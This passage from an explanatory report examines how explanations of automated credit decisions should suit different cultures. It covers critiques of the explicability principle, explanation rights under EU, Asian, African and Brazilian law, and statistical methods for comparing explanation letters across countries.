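Both of these views assume that explanation matters a great deal. *AI4People*, a European framework from 2018, made it an ethical principle called explicability, which combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). The framework placed explicability beside four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly.

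In *Should we trust machines?* (2021), Mary Carman and Benjamin Rosman examined whether AI research in Africa should adopt explicability. They point out that very few African voices had shaped the international frameworks. Respect for autonomy, for example, may not be a universal principle, since critics in bioethics say it neglects the communitarian values common across Africa. If explanations are meant partly to let individuals decide for themselves, explicability might matter less where people put the community first.

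Carman and Rosman still argue that explicability can serve African interests and help researchers with technical problems in machine learning. They object to people adopting it without first asking whether they should.

*From What to How* (2019) goes further and describes the idea that explanation is the key to accountability as inherently Western. *Whose responsibility?*, a 2026 review, finds that many African scholars object when frameworks present principles such as transparency and accountability as universal. These criticisms are about where the principles came from and who wrote them, and they don't show that people outside the West care less about transparency or accountability.

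Effoduh's interviews suggest that some people care a lot about explanations. Several Kenyan farmers had become keen to know how their image software reached its results. Currency dealers in Nigeria wanted the names of the people who had built their forecasting app, so that they could tell customers who asked where the forecasts came from. The dealers wanted something closer to accountability than to an understanding of how the app worked. All of these farmers and dealers already used AI, so they may have been more curious than people who did not.

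How people rank principles matters in practice only when the principles conflict. A clinic without a doctor might have to choose between an accurate system that nobody can explain and a less accurate one that nurses can follow. Its patients could reasonably prefer the more accurate system, even if patients near a large hospital could reasonably prefer the one that staff can follow. The bank does not have to make this choice, because it can tell the applicant which figures it used without making its predictions worse.

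Some critics doubt that explicability is a separate principle. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* responds to the argument that, in medicine, the other four principles already cover everything explicability requires. Even if the critics are right, the applicant should still see the figures, because refusing her a loan because of a wrong date harms her and treats her unjustly.

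Communitarian values may have more influence on who should hear an explanation. Gwagwa and colleagues describe relational autonomy, in which the community helps a person choose well. An applicant who sees her decisions this way may want to discuss the refusal with her family. The bank should let her invite them rather than include them by default, since the letter lists her debts.

### What the bank can change

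In the earlier example, the bank refused an applicant because it had recorded eight months in her job instead of two years. A letter citing only the rule would be true, and it might satisfy her if she cared most about the bank treating everyone alike. But the letter would not mention the eight months, so she could not see the mistake. Being satisfied would also give her a reason not to complain, and the error would go uncorrected.

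The bank could give both the rule and the figures: "We lend only to applicants who score 60 or more, and this applies to everyone. The average applicant scores 65, and you scored 52. Your income added 3 points, your debts of €12,000 took away 10, and your eight months in your job took away 6." This short letter is both externalist and internalist. She could see from it that the bank has the wrong date. Her two years in the job, slightly longer than average, would have added 2 points instead of taking away 6, so her score should have been 60. In another country the bank could begin with the points and end with the rule.

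Changes of form, order or messenger leave the facts in place, but they carry risks of their own.

| What changes | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A recording in the applicant's own language | The translation changes the meaning |
| Order | The rule comes before the figures | She stops reading once the rule has satisfied her |
| Messenger | A local adviser explains the refusal | She believes the adviser even if the reason is empty |
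| Content, by leaving something out | The letter gives only the rule | She can't find the mistake |
| Content, by adding something | The letter lists relevant facts that the system ignores | The letter becomes too long |

The bank probably has some freedom over the form of its explanations. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that explanations raised trust in a system whether they consisted of rules, pictures or ordinary language. Trust does not show that people understood the explanations, so the bank would still have to check that applicants can find the eight months in every version. The order needs more care, because explanations sharply reduced people's wish to ask questions. The figures should appear near the rule, not on a second page.

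Who gives an explanation can make a large difference to how people receive it. Effoduh describes a women's health organisation in Tanzania that used an AI system to interpret ultrasound scans. The system sometimes reported a possible problem without giving a reason, or changed its assessment between scans, which worried some women. The staff, mostly midwives and public health specialists, asked the developers for training. They then explained the measurements in Swahili, using familiar stories, and described possible errors and when a woman needed a further check. Effoduh reports that the women understood the system better and trusted it more, though this is a fieldwork observation and not a measured effect.

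A human messenger can also make a bad explanation more convincing. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. The Tanzanian midwives were valuable because they had learned where the system could go wrong. A bank adviser who knows only the rule would give the applicant the same inadequate explanation as the letter, in a friendlier way.

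Culture can also be a good reason to add information to an explanation. Many people in Kenya save and borrow through a *chama*, an informal group whose members pay in regularly and share the pooled money. Effoduh found no credit-scoring tool in sub-Saharan Africa that could account for how reliable people are in such a group. A lender in Nairobi could state in its refusal letter that its system ignores the applicant's ten years of payments to a *chama*. She may like that letter less than one that doesn't mention this, but it would give her grounds to ask for a review.

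## What do laws and standards on explanation require, and whom do they assume as the reader?

A right to explanation legally entitles a person affected by an automated decision to be told the reasons for it. The EU, China, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya have some version of this right. Their laws differ in who may ask, what the organisation has to explain, how intelligible the explanation must be and to whom, and whether a person has to review the decision. None of them requires the explanation to satisfy the person who receives it.

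### Data protection law in the EU

The refused loan resembles an example in the preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since 2018, which mentions the "automatic refusal of an online credit application". Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the applicant's explicit consent. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

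Lawyers argued for years about whether those words amount to a right to explanation, because only the preamble uses the word "explanation". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), decided that they do. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

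An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the agency had to tell her much more, including the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the agency to disclose the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU held that the woman had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For this kind of scoring, the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

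A counterfactual can fail to reveal a mistake in the bank's records. The judgment partly protects against this by requiring the explanation to also let the applicant understand which of her personal data the system used. Another part of Article 15 gives her access to the data themselves, so she may need to request both the explanation and the data to check for mistakes.

The agency had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. It also held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever access would compromise a business secret.

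The judgment also shows how much a legal standard can change in translation. The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR require useful information, the Romanian version relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish versions important information. The English "meaningful" and the German *aussagekräftig* can mean either that the information is intelligible or that it is valuable. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation in any EU country should be useful, relevant and easy to understand.

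### The average reader

The GDPR requires organisations to use clear and plain language. According to IAPP's *What's new in WP29's final guidelines on transparency*, EU data protection authorities consider information intelligible if an "average member of the intended audience" would understand it. In their draft guidelines, they told organisations to find out how much that average member understands. They replaced this instruction in the final version with an expectation that organisations use what they already know about the people whose data they collect.

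This standard considers whether the actual recipients can understand an explanation, but only as a group. If most of the bank's customers have finished school and read German well, a letter can meet the standard even though a recent immigrant can't follow it. The guidelines expect a translation when an organisation targets speakers of another language, which helps her only if the bank was seeking customers who speak hers. The guidelines also let the bank judge what its customers understand, and the experiments on empty explanations give the bank a reason not to rely on whether customers seem satisfied.

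### When an employee makes the final decision

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having an employee sign every refusal. The CJEU limited one version of this tactic in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an agency's score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to give someone a contract. If a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 may still not apply.

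The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive closes much of this gap for loans. It covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing, even if an employee makes the final decision. According to the text reproduced by the legal website Lawplayer, consumers have a right to human intervention, which includes a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment. Consumers can also express their views and request a review. EU countries had to apply the directive through national laws from 20 November 2026.

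The directive therefore makes the explanation part of the customer's dealings with a person. That may suit people who care more about having someone take responsibility for the decision than about the reasons for it.

### The AI Act and its two kinds of reader

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems whether or not they process personal data. Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with other sensitive uses. The Act's rules on explanation are written for two kinds of reader.

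One assumed reader is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". They must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. These instructions could be clear to a bank's risk department but incomprehensible to an applicant.

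The other reader is the person affected by the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Her own judgment therefore helps determine whether she may ask for an explanation, but not whether the explanation is good enough.

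The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The article has no equivalent warning about employees who hesitate to contradict a superior.

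Most of these rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then, including old scoring models, will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly.

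It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone Article 86, so on a plain reading the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay her right.

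Article 86 may matter less for loans than it first appears, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published the opinion that Article 86 remains secondary to the GDPR. The article is more useful where an employee makes the decision with the help of a high-risk system and no other law requires an explanation.

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants guidelines to strengthen the right to explanation. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recommends that organisations explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and that any organisation that thinks it owes no explanation be required to say why within a short deadline. BEUC also argues that an explanation should contain enough for a consumer to recognise a breach of the law, such as a lack of effective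 human oversight. An explanation that satisfied the consumer but hid such a breach would therefore be inadequate.

### Laws in Asia, Africa and Brazil

The table compares the two general EU rights with six laws from outside the EU. China's Personal Information Protection Law, Brazil's General Data Protection Law, Kenya's Data Protection Act and India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act are broad privacy laws like the GDPR. South Korea has a privacy law of this kind and an AI Basic Act.

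| Law and starting date | Decisions covered | What the person can learn | How clear it must be | Review by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR (2018) | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles applied to her data | Concise and intelligible to the average member of the audience | On request, if the bank relies on a contract or consent |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 (August 2026, but effect before December 2027 uncertain) | Based on a listed high-risk system, with similar effects | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Clear and meaningful | Not under this article |
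| China: Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Automated, with a major effect on her rights and interests | An explanation, with no list of contents | Privacy notices must be in clear, easily understood language | She may refuse a solely automated decision |
| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 (2024) | Fully automated, with a significant effect | The result, the main types of data, and the main criteria and procedure | Concise and meaningful | On request, with exceptions |
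| South Korea: AI Basic Act (January 2026) | Those with a serious effect on life, safety or basic rights | The main criteria and principles, as far as is technically and reasonably possible | Clear and meaningful | Businesses must arrange human oversight of high-impact AI |
| Brazil: General Data Protection Law (2020) | Solely automated, affecting her interests | The criteria and procedures, except trade secrets | Clear and adequate | A review, but not necessarily by a person |
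| Kenya: Data Protection Act (2019) | Solely automated, with legal or significant effects | That the decision was automated and, under later regulations, the logic involved | Meaningful | She may ask for a new decision that is not solely automated |
| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act (passed in 2023) | No specific right for automated decisions | A summary of her data | Privacy notices must be available in English and 22 Indian languages | None |

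China's law gives an applicant a right to an explanation but does not list what the explanation must contain. The article that grants this right would not itself stop a bank in Shanghai from offering a feature attribution, a counterfactual or an account of its lending policy. People can separately ask an organisation to explain its rules for handling personal data.

South Korea's AI Basic Act classes loan screening as high-impact. One of the Act's basic principles is that affected people should be able to receive an explanation, but it sets out no detailed procedure for demanding one. It does require AI businesses to draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the results of high-impact systems. When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

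Brazilian law allows a machine to review another machine's decision. Congress tried to require a human reviewer in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the requirement. In December 2024, the Senate passed an AI bill that would give people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation and to human review. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies.

India's Act has the strongest wording on language but the weakest on explanation. Organisations must offer their privacy notices in any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution, a requirement that accounts for the actual reader more than a general demand for plain language does. But these notices describe how an organisation will use a person's data, and the Act gives that person no right to learn why a system refused them. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months, until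 May 2027, before the main duties apply.

### International principles and technical standards

The OECD's AI principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, are not legally binding. The principle on transparency and explainability calls for meaningful information that suits the context. Where feasible and useful, people affected by a system should receive plain, easily understood information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output. Those adversely affected should receive enough information to challenge the output. The principles do not specify who decides whether an explanation is useful, but in practice it is likely to be the organisation that has to provide it.

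The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council members, to take effect, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. Those countries must ensure that people whose human rights an AI system may significantly affect can get enough information to contest decisions based substantially on the system's use. The treaty does not require that people find the information satisfying, and it lets each country decide what form the explanation takes.

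*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the US standards agency NIST, focuses more on the recipient than the other technical texts do. It asks that a system give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that the intended recipients can understand this explanation, that the explanation correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and that the system operate only within the conditions it was designed for. NIST recognises that people with different knowledge and experience may need different explanations. It also treats understanding and accuracy as separate requirements, so an explanation that everybody finds clear can still fail if it is inaccurate.

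NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary. It recommends adapting descriptions of a system to the user's role, knowledge and skill, but does not include culture in that list.

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand, but it does not specify which humans. A later document, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), matches methods of explanation to the aims of different stakeholders, such as researchers, companies, policymakers and end users. For credit scoring, the end user would normally be the loan officer, so a developer could consult the bank about its needs without meeting any refused applicants.

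### Do these texts export a Western idea of explanation?

Much of the vocabulary in these laws comes from Europe. A French law of 1978 entitled people to know and contest the reasoning used in automated processing when an organisation applied the results to them. The EU's data protection directive of 1995 gave people access to the "logic involved" in automated decisions, a phrase repeated in the GDPR and in Kenya's regulations of 2021.

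Kenya's Act borrows even more directly. Its basic right closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR, and its procedure for asking an organisation to reconsider an automated decision follows the UK's Data Protection Act of 2018 almost word for word. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation, as does the EU's AI Act, which became law a few months earlier. The shared wording suggests borrowing, but the phrase is common enough that the drafters could have chosen it independently.

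But countries have not copied everything. The Chinese article on automated decisions also bans unreasonable differences in price, a response to public anger at apps that charged loyal customers more. Brazil kept the right to a review but dropped the requirement that a human carry it out. India chose not to include a right to explanation. Brazil's 2011 law on credit records already let people learn the main criteria behind an assessment of their credit risk, well before the GDPR but after the EU's 1995 directive.

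The words "logic", "criteria" and "procedure" can refer to the bank's lending rule as well as to a system's decision parameters, so they don't require the internalist explanations that Peters and Carman expect to suit Western users best. The CJEU noted that the Czech version of the GDPR uses a word for procedure and the Polish version a word for principles, and the court's own formula combines the two. A bank could therefore explain its 60-point rule as part of a lawful answer, provided it also told the applicant which of her data it had used.

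Rules requiring officials to give reasons also existed outside the West. China's Tang Code of 653 required judges to quote the relevant law in full when they convicted someone. A judge who failed to do so faced thirty strokes with a light stick. In serious cases, officials had to summon the prisoner and his family, tell them the offence and record whether he accepted the judgment. If he did not, he could argue his case and officials had to re-examine it.

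This procedure is very different from a modern right, and the duty to quote the law probably served the judges' superiors more than the prisoner. Still, it combines an externalist reason, the text of the law, with a hearing for someone who rejects it. It also includes the family, whose involvement the data protection laws leave to the individual.

Some modern duties to give reasons are stronger outside the West than within it. Indian courts expect officials to issue "speaking orders", which include the reasons for the decision, while English courts recognise no general duty to give reasons. Kenya's 2010 constitution entitles people to written reasons when administrative action is likely to harm their rights. Both countries built on English common law, so their traditions are not wholly separate from Western ones. These duties also developed mainly to control public officials, so they may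 not help a private bank's customer.

The more convincing criticism concerns who receives an explanation and how. Effoduh argues that the OECD's principle, which has influenced AI policy worldwide, is too narrow from an African perspective. It focuses on disclosure to people who deal with an AI system, whereas Effoduh asks whether they can understand, accept and trust its results within their own society. He proposes human explainers, comparable to midwives or to griots, the West African storytellers who preserve a community's history. He also argues that people should be able to adapt explanations to their own dialects and familiar expressions, and that communities as well as individuals should be able to understand the system.

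The OECD's wording, that information should suit the context, permits all of this but doesn't require any of it, so a company can claim to follow the principle by publishing a page in plain English. India's rule on languages shows that lawmakers can be more specific. A law could also let an applicant name a relative or local adviser to receive the explanation with her.

Effoduh's aim of acceptance and trust has its own risk, because people often trust empty or false explanations. The OECD's aim of enabling people to challenge a result protects them better against such explanations. A human explainer who knows the system's weaknesses could serve both aims.

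Bhatt (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Legal Ethos*, proposed another way to combine a shared standard with local differences. The method would use the same five indicators to judge explainable AI in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Brazil and Russia, but weight them differently in each country. The weights would reflect each country's priorities, but a government could also give little weight to whatever its own systems do badly.

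### The refused loan in Frankfurt and Seoul

Suppose the applicant lives in Frankfurt, the bank's decision was fully automated, and she asks for the reasons. Under the GDPR, the bank could not give her only its 60-point rule, because she would not learn which of her data the system had used. It also could not send her only the code of a complex model. A lawful answer might read: "We used your income of €30,000, your debts of €12,000 and your eight months with your employer. If you had owed €4,000, or had been in your job for 24 months, you would have got the loan."

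If the bank has recorded the wrong starting date for her job, she can now see the mistake. The GDPR does not expressly require the explanation to include the eight-month figure, but she can get it by asking for a copy of her data. She can then have the date corrected, contest the refusal and ask for a person to intervene. If a loan officer had used the score to make the decision, the Consumer Credit Directive should entitle her to an explanation and a review through German law.

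An applicant in Seoul would rely mainly on South Korea's Credit Information Act, which has specifically covered automated credit assessments since 2020. She can ask whether the bank used an automated assessment and, if so, for the result, the main criteria and an outline of the information used. The bank might tell her that she scored 52, that it requires 60, and that it considered her income, her debts and how long she had been in her job.

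An outline may not include the eight months, so she too might have to ask separately for her data. Once she finds the error, she can demand that the bank correct it and recalculate the score. She can also submit other information she thinks would help her. But this rule applies only if no employee took part in the assessment. If a loan officer did, she would have to rely on the more general principle in the AI Basic Act.

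The two applicants would therefore receive much the same facts, although the psychological research suggests they might prefer different explanations. Both answers could include the bank's rule and the data behind the score. Both applicants would also have to know that they could ask, and neither law guarantees that the bank's first letter contains more than a refusal.

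## How can an explanation standard be tested and adapted across cultures?

Suppose the bank sends refused applicants in Frankfurt and Seoul letters containing the same facts and wants to know whether the two letters work equally well. Comparing customers' average satisfaction ratings in the two cities could mislead the bank, because the translated questions may mean different things, people in the two countries may use the rating scale differently, and the two groups may differ in age or schooling as much as in culture.

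### Translation

The usual safeguard is back-translation. One person translates the questionnaire, another translates it back without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches obvious errors but can miss changes in meaning. The Hindi word in the jaundice app, *bhavishyavaanee*, also means "prophecy", but a second translator could well have turned it back into "prediction", and nobody would have noticed the other meaning.

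Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed a 22-statement trust questionnaire for Chinese and American adults. They translated it in both directions and found no ambiguities in interviews or a pretest. Yet Chinese and American participants with the same underlying level of trust answered some statements differently.

Cognitive interviews, in which people read a question or a letter and explain in their own words what it means, can find problems that translators miss. *The Water Insecurity Experiences (WISE) Scales* combined such interviews with surveys, and its questions worked in much the same way in the United States, Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil and Uganda. A scale measuring satisfaction with explanations may not work as consistently across countries, because people may find it harder to judge how far an explanation satisfies them than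 to report their experiences with water.

Sometimes the idea behind a question differs between cultures, and translation cannot fix that. *Correction for measurement error in invariance testing* gives the example of a study in which the belief that outside forces control what happens to a person had negative connotations in individualist cultures and positive ones in collectivist cultures. If the bank asks whether its letter left applicants feeling in control, a "no" may be a complaint in one country but not in the other.

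Researchers also change the wording of established scales. One statement in Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale begins "From the explanation, I understand how". *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) changes this to "Through the explanation, I know how". The new wording can change the meaning, because an applicant may know that her debts counted against her without understanding why they counted so much.

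### Habits in using rating scales

People have different response styles, meaning that they differ in how readily they agree with statements and how often they choose the ends or the middle of a scale, whatever the question. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarises a survey of 26 countries in which respondents in Japan agreed least, disagreed most and used the middle of the scale most. Respondents in China also favoured the middle and avoided the extremes, while those in India and Malaysia showed nearly the opposite pattern. Researchers usually label all four cultures collectivist, so the label does not predict how people will use a scale.

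Similar differences exist within Europe. *Clusters of cultures* cites research in which people in Spain, Italy and Greece agreed with statements more readily than people in Germany, France and England. Older and less educated people also tend to agree more.

Response styles, such as a tendency to choose extreme ratings, can be mistaken for cultural differences. A study of 45 countries concluded that people's experiences of love grow more intense as countries develop, but only up to a point. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed the answers to allow for national differences in the use of extreme ratings. The curve became about half as strong and could no longer be distinguished from no curve. They recommend trying several corrections, because nobody knows which is best for a given dataset.

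The bank could reduce the problem by asking applicants to rank several letters instead of rating each one. Harzing reports that ranking removed these response styles completely, while replacing a five-point scale with a seven-point one only reduced the use of the middle and the extremes. However, a ranking can't show whether even the best letter is good enough. Testing everyone in English is a worse solution. Harzing found that national differences shrink when people answer in English, so the bank might miss a real difference between its customers.

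### Measurement invariance

Statisticians describe the answer to a question with an equation, which Cheung (2025) writes as x = τ + λξ + δ. For the bank's questionnaire it reads:

answer = intercept + loading × satisfaction + error

The bank wants to know customers' satisfaction but can't observe it directly. We set zero at the average satisfaction with the present letter in Frankfurt. The intercept is the answer we would expect from someone at that average, and the loading is how many points the answer rises for each extra unit of satisfaction. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a slip of the finger.

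A questionnaire has measurement invariance if its intercepts and loadings are the same in each country. Suppose a bank uses a questionnaire to measure customer satisfaction in Frankfurt and Seoul. The loading is 0.8 in both cities, but the intercept is 3.3 in Frankfurt and 3.7 in Seoul because of a difference in translation or response style. The bank tests its current letter and a new one, which raises real satisfaction by 0.5 units in both cities.

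| City and letter | Real satisfaction | Calculation | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, present letter | 0 | 3.3 + 0.8 × 0 | 3.3 |
| Seoul, present letter | 0 | 3.7 + 0.8 × 0 | 3.7 |
| Frankfurt, new letter | 0.5 | 3.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Seoul, new letter | 0.5 | 3.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 4.1 |

Applicants in the two cities are equally satisfied with each letter, but satisfaction scores in Seoul are 0.4 points too high for both. This error makes the current letter in Seoul look as good as the new one in Frankfurt.

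The new letter still improves the average by 0.4 points in both cities, because the intercept cancels out when the bank subtracts one Seoul average from another. The bank therefore needs only equal loadings to compare how much a letter helps in each country. If the loading in Seoul were 0.4, the same real improvement would show up as 0.2 points, and the bank would wrongly conclude that the new letter helps less there. A high intercept can also hide an improvement if most people already give the top answer.

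*Building Trust in Governmental and Educational Authorities in Adolescence* used this reasoning to compare age groups in Serbia. After the researchers removed one faulty question, the loadings were equal across age groups but some intercepts were not. They compared the effects of their experiment across ages but advised caution about differences in average trust.

To test for invariance, researchers force the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal across countries and check whether the equation still fits the answers. But a habit of agreeing with everything can pass this test because, as Cheung explains, equal intercepts mean that every question shows the same difference between the groups. If people in Seoul habitually add 0.4 points to all eight satisfaction statements, and the loadings are alike, the gap is the same on every question and the software reports it as greater satisfaction.

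Statements that a satisfied person would reject, such as "This letter left out something I needed to know", help reveal this habit. Another remedy is the anchoring vignette, which *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes* examined with refugees. Everyone rates the same short description of another person, and researchers use those ratings to adjust people's answers about themselves. The bank could describe an applicant who receives a bare refusal and ask how satisfied that applicant would be. But this method assumes that people in both countries see the case the same way, and the bank is running its test because they may not.

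Many questionnaires fail tests of whether their results are comparable across cultures, or have not been fully tested. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) reports that exact equality between groups rarely holds, and describes newer methods that tolerate small differences. The paper on *GAAIS-J*, a Japanese version of a questionnaire on attitudes to AI, reports that the Japanese version had the same structure as the original, but whether answers in the two languages are comparable had not yet been tested.

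How much this matters is disputed. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. The loadings were equal across countries, but the intercepts were not. They kept the two of the questionnaire's four parts that they could make comparable and adjusted the scores. As a result, 62 countries changed rank, one by 15 places. Most of this movement came from dropping half the questions. The adjustment alone moved 36 countries, and the median move was one place. The overall order hardly changed. This evidence suggests that the bank could put some trust in a large gap between two countries, but not in a small one.

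### Matching the samples

Sun and colleagues recruited Chinese participants through the platform Credamo and Americans through Prolific, as Carroll and colleagues had done. In their second survey, the Americans were ten years older on average, and 52% were women, compared with 68% of the Chinese participants. On average, Chinese participants rated the importance of AI in their daily lives 2.6 points higher than Americans did in the first survey, but only 0.9 points higher in the second. Culture can't have changed so much within a few months, so who took part probably explains much of the difference between the surveys.

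The problem grows with the number of countries. For *Life satisfaction around the world* (2025), Swami, Stieger and colleagues surveyed 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages. Their Japanese sample was all women. In the Philippines, everyone who answered in English was a man, while those who answered in Tagalog were mostly women and on average about 13 years older. Such differences between samples may be one reason that different language versions within a country did not have equal intercepts.

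A large sample can also be geographically narrow. In one of the studies in *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), 454 of the 711 participants lived in Asia, seven in North America and none in Africa.

Better samples are possible. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Professional translators prepared the material, and the researchers found that preferences varied widely within every country. They tested chatbot answers to everyday requests, but a study of refusal letters could recruit people the same way. It would also need to include some people who can't take part online, such as borrowers with little schooling.

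Even matched national samples can't separate the effects of culture from those of banks, courts and consumer law, but comparing communities that share these institutions can help. Harzing found that Malaysians of Chinese descent used rating scales differently from Malays, and generally fell between Malays and people in China. The bank could test its letters with both communities in Malaysia and with people in China. A preference that Malaysian Chinese share with people in China but not with Malays would point to culture, while one that both Malaysian communities share would point to the country's institutions.

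A published comparison should report where and how the researchers recruited participants, the languages they used, and the participants' age, schooling and experience with credit. It should also give the effect of each letter in each country, with its margin of error, and how much people within each country differed.

### How many people?

Researchers often measure the effect of an explanation in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is one point on a five-point scale, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations is 0.3 points. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist (its significance level). These two standards correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula for the size of each group, where d is the effect:

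n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For an effect of 0.3, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175 readers each for the current letter and the new one.

To find out whether the new letter helps more in Frankfurt than in Seoul, the bank has to subtract the letter's effect in Seoul from its effect in Frankfurt. Each effect has its own random error, and the errors add up, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting a difference of 0.3 between the effects takes about 350 people in each of four groups, or 1,400 in all. That is a large difference, equivalent to a letter that helps by 0.3 in one city and not at all in the other. If the letter helps by 0.3 in one city and 0.15 in the other, the bank needs about 5,600 people.

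Many user studies are much smaller. Shymanski and colleagues had 63 people in each of three groups, enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.5 standard deviations. *Explaining AI Without Code* had ten people in each of two groups, enough to reliably detect only effects well above one standard deviation. Said and colleagues' comparison of Germans and South Koreans had 297 participants. If each participant had seen one of two versions, with equal numbers in every group, the study could have reliably detected a difference between the countries' effects only if it was at least about 0.65 standard deviations.

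If every participant rated both letters and the ratings correlated at 0.5, the study would need about 350 participants in total instead of 1,400 who each rated one. But people judge explanations differently when they can compare them, and real applicants receive only one letter. Participants who spot a mistake in one letter will also look for it in the other.

Finding no significant difference does not show that a letter works equally well in both countries. With 350 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the letter's effects in the two countries is about 0.21 standard deviations. The bank should decide beforehand how large a difference it would tolerate, and claim the letter works equally well only if the whole range of plausible values falls within that limit.

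### What to measure besides satisfaction

People can be satisfied with an empty explanation, so the bank needs to measure what they can do with its letter.

To test comprehension, the bank could ask people which figures it used, which of them lowered the score most, and whether paying off €8,000 of debt would have changed the result. Shymanski and colleagues paid test participants more for better answers, which discourages guessing. They also cite an experiment in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test. Researchers should therefore ask about satisfaction before the test, and perhaps again after it.

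To test **correct reliance**, researchers can give loan officers in each country the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations and score their responses to each kind separately. Paterakis and colleagues describe an experiment with over 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's decisions, including incorrect ones.

**Success in contesting an error.** Each participant could play the applicant and receive a folder with her payslips, her debts and an employment contract from two years ago. In half of the letters, the bank wrongly states that she has been in the job for eight months. Researchers then record whether participants notice the mistake, can say what is wrong, and find the right way to complain. The other half contain no mistake, so that researchers can tell whether an explanation helps people find errors or only makes them more likely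 to complain.

Researchers should record noticing and complaining separately. If people in Seoul notice the wrong date as often as people in Frankfurt but complain less, the letter has helped them spot the mistake and something else is holding them back, perhaps the complaints procedure or what they expect from banks. Yes-or-no measures like these need samples of similar size. When about half the participants notice the mistake, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations is about 15 percentage points.

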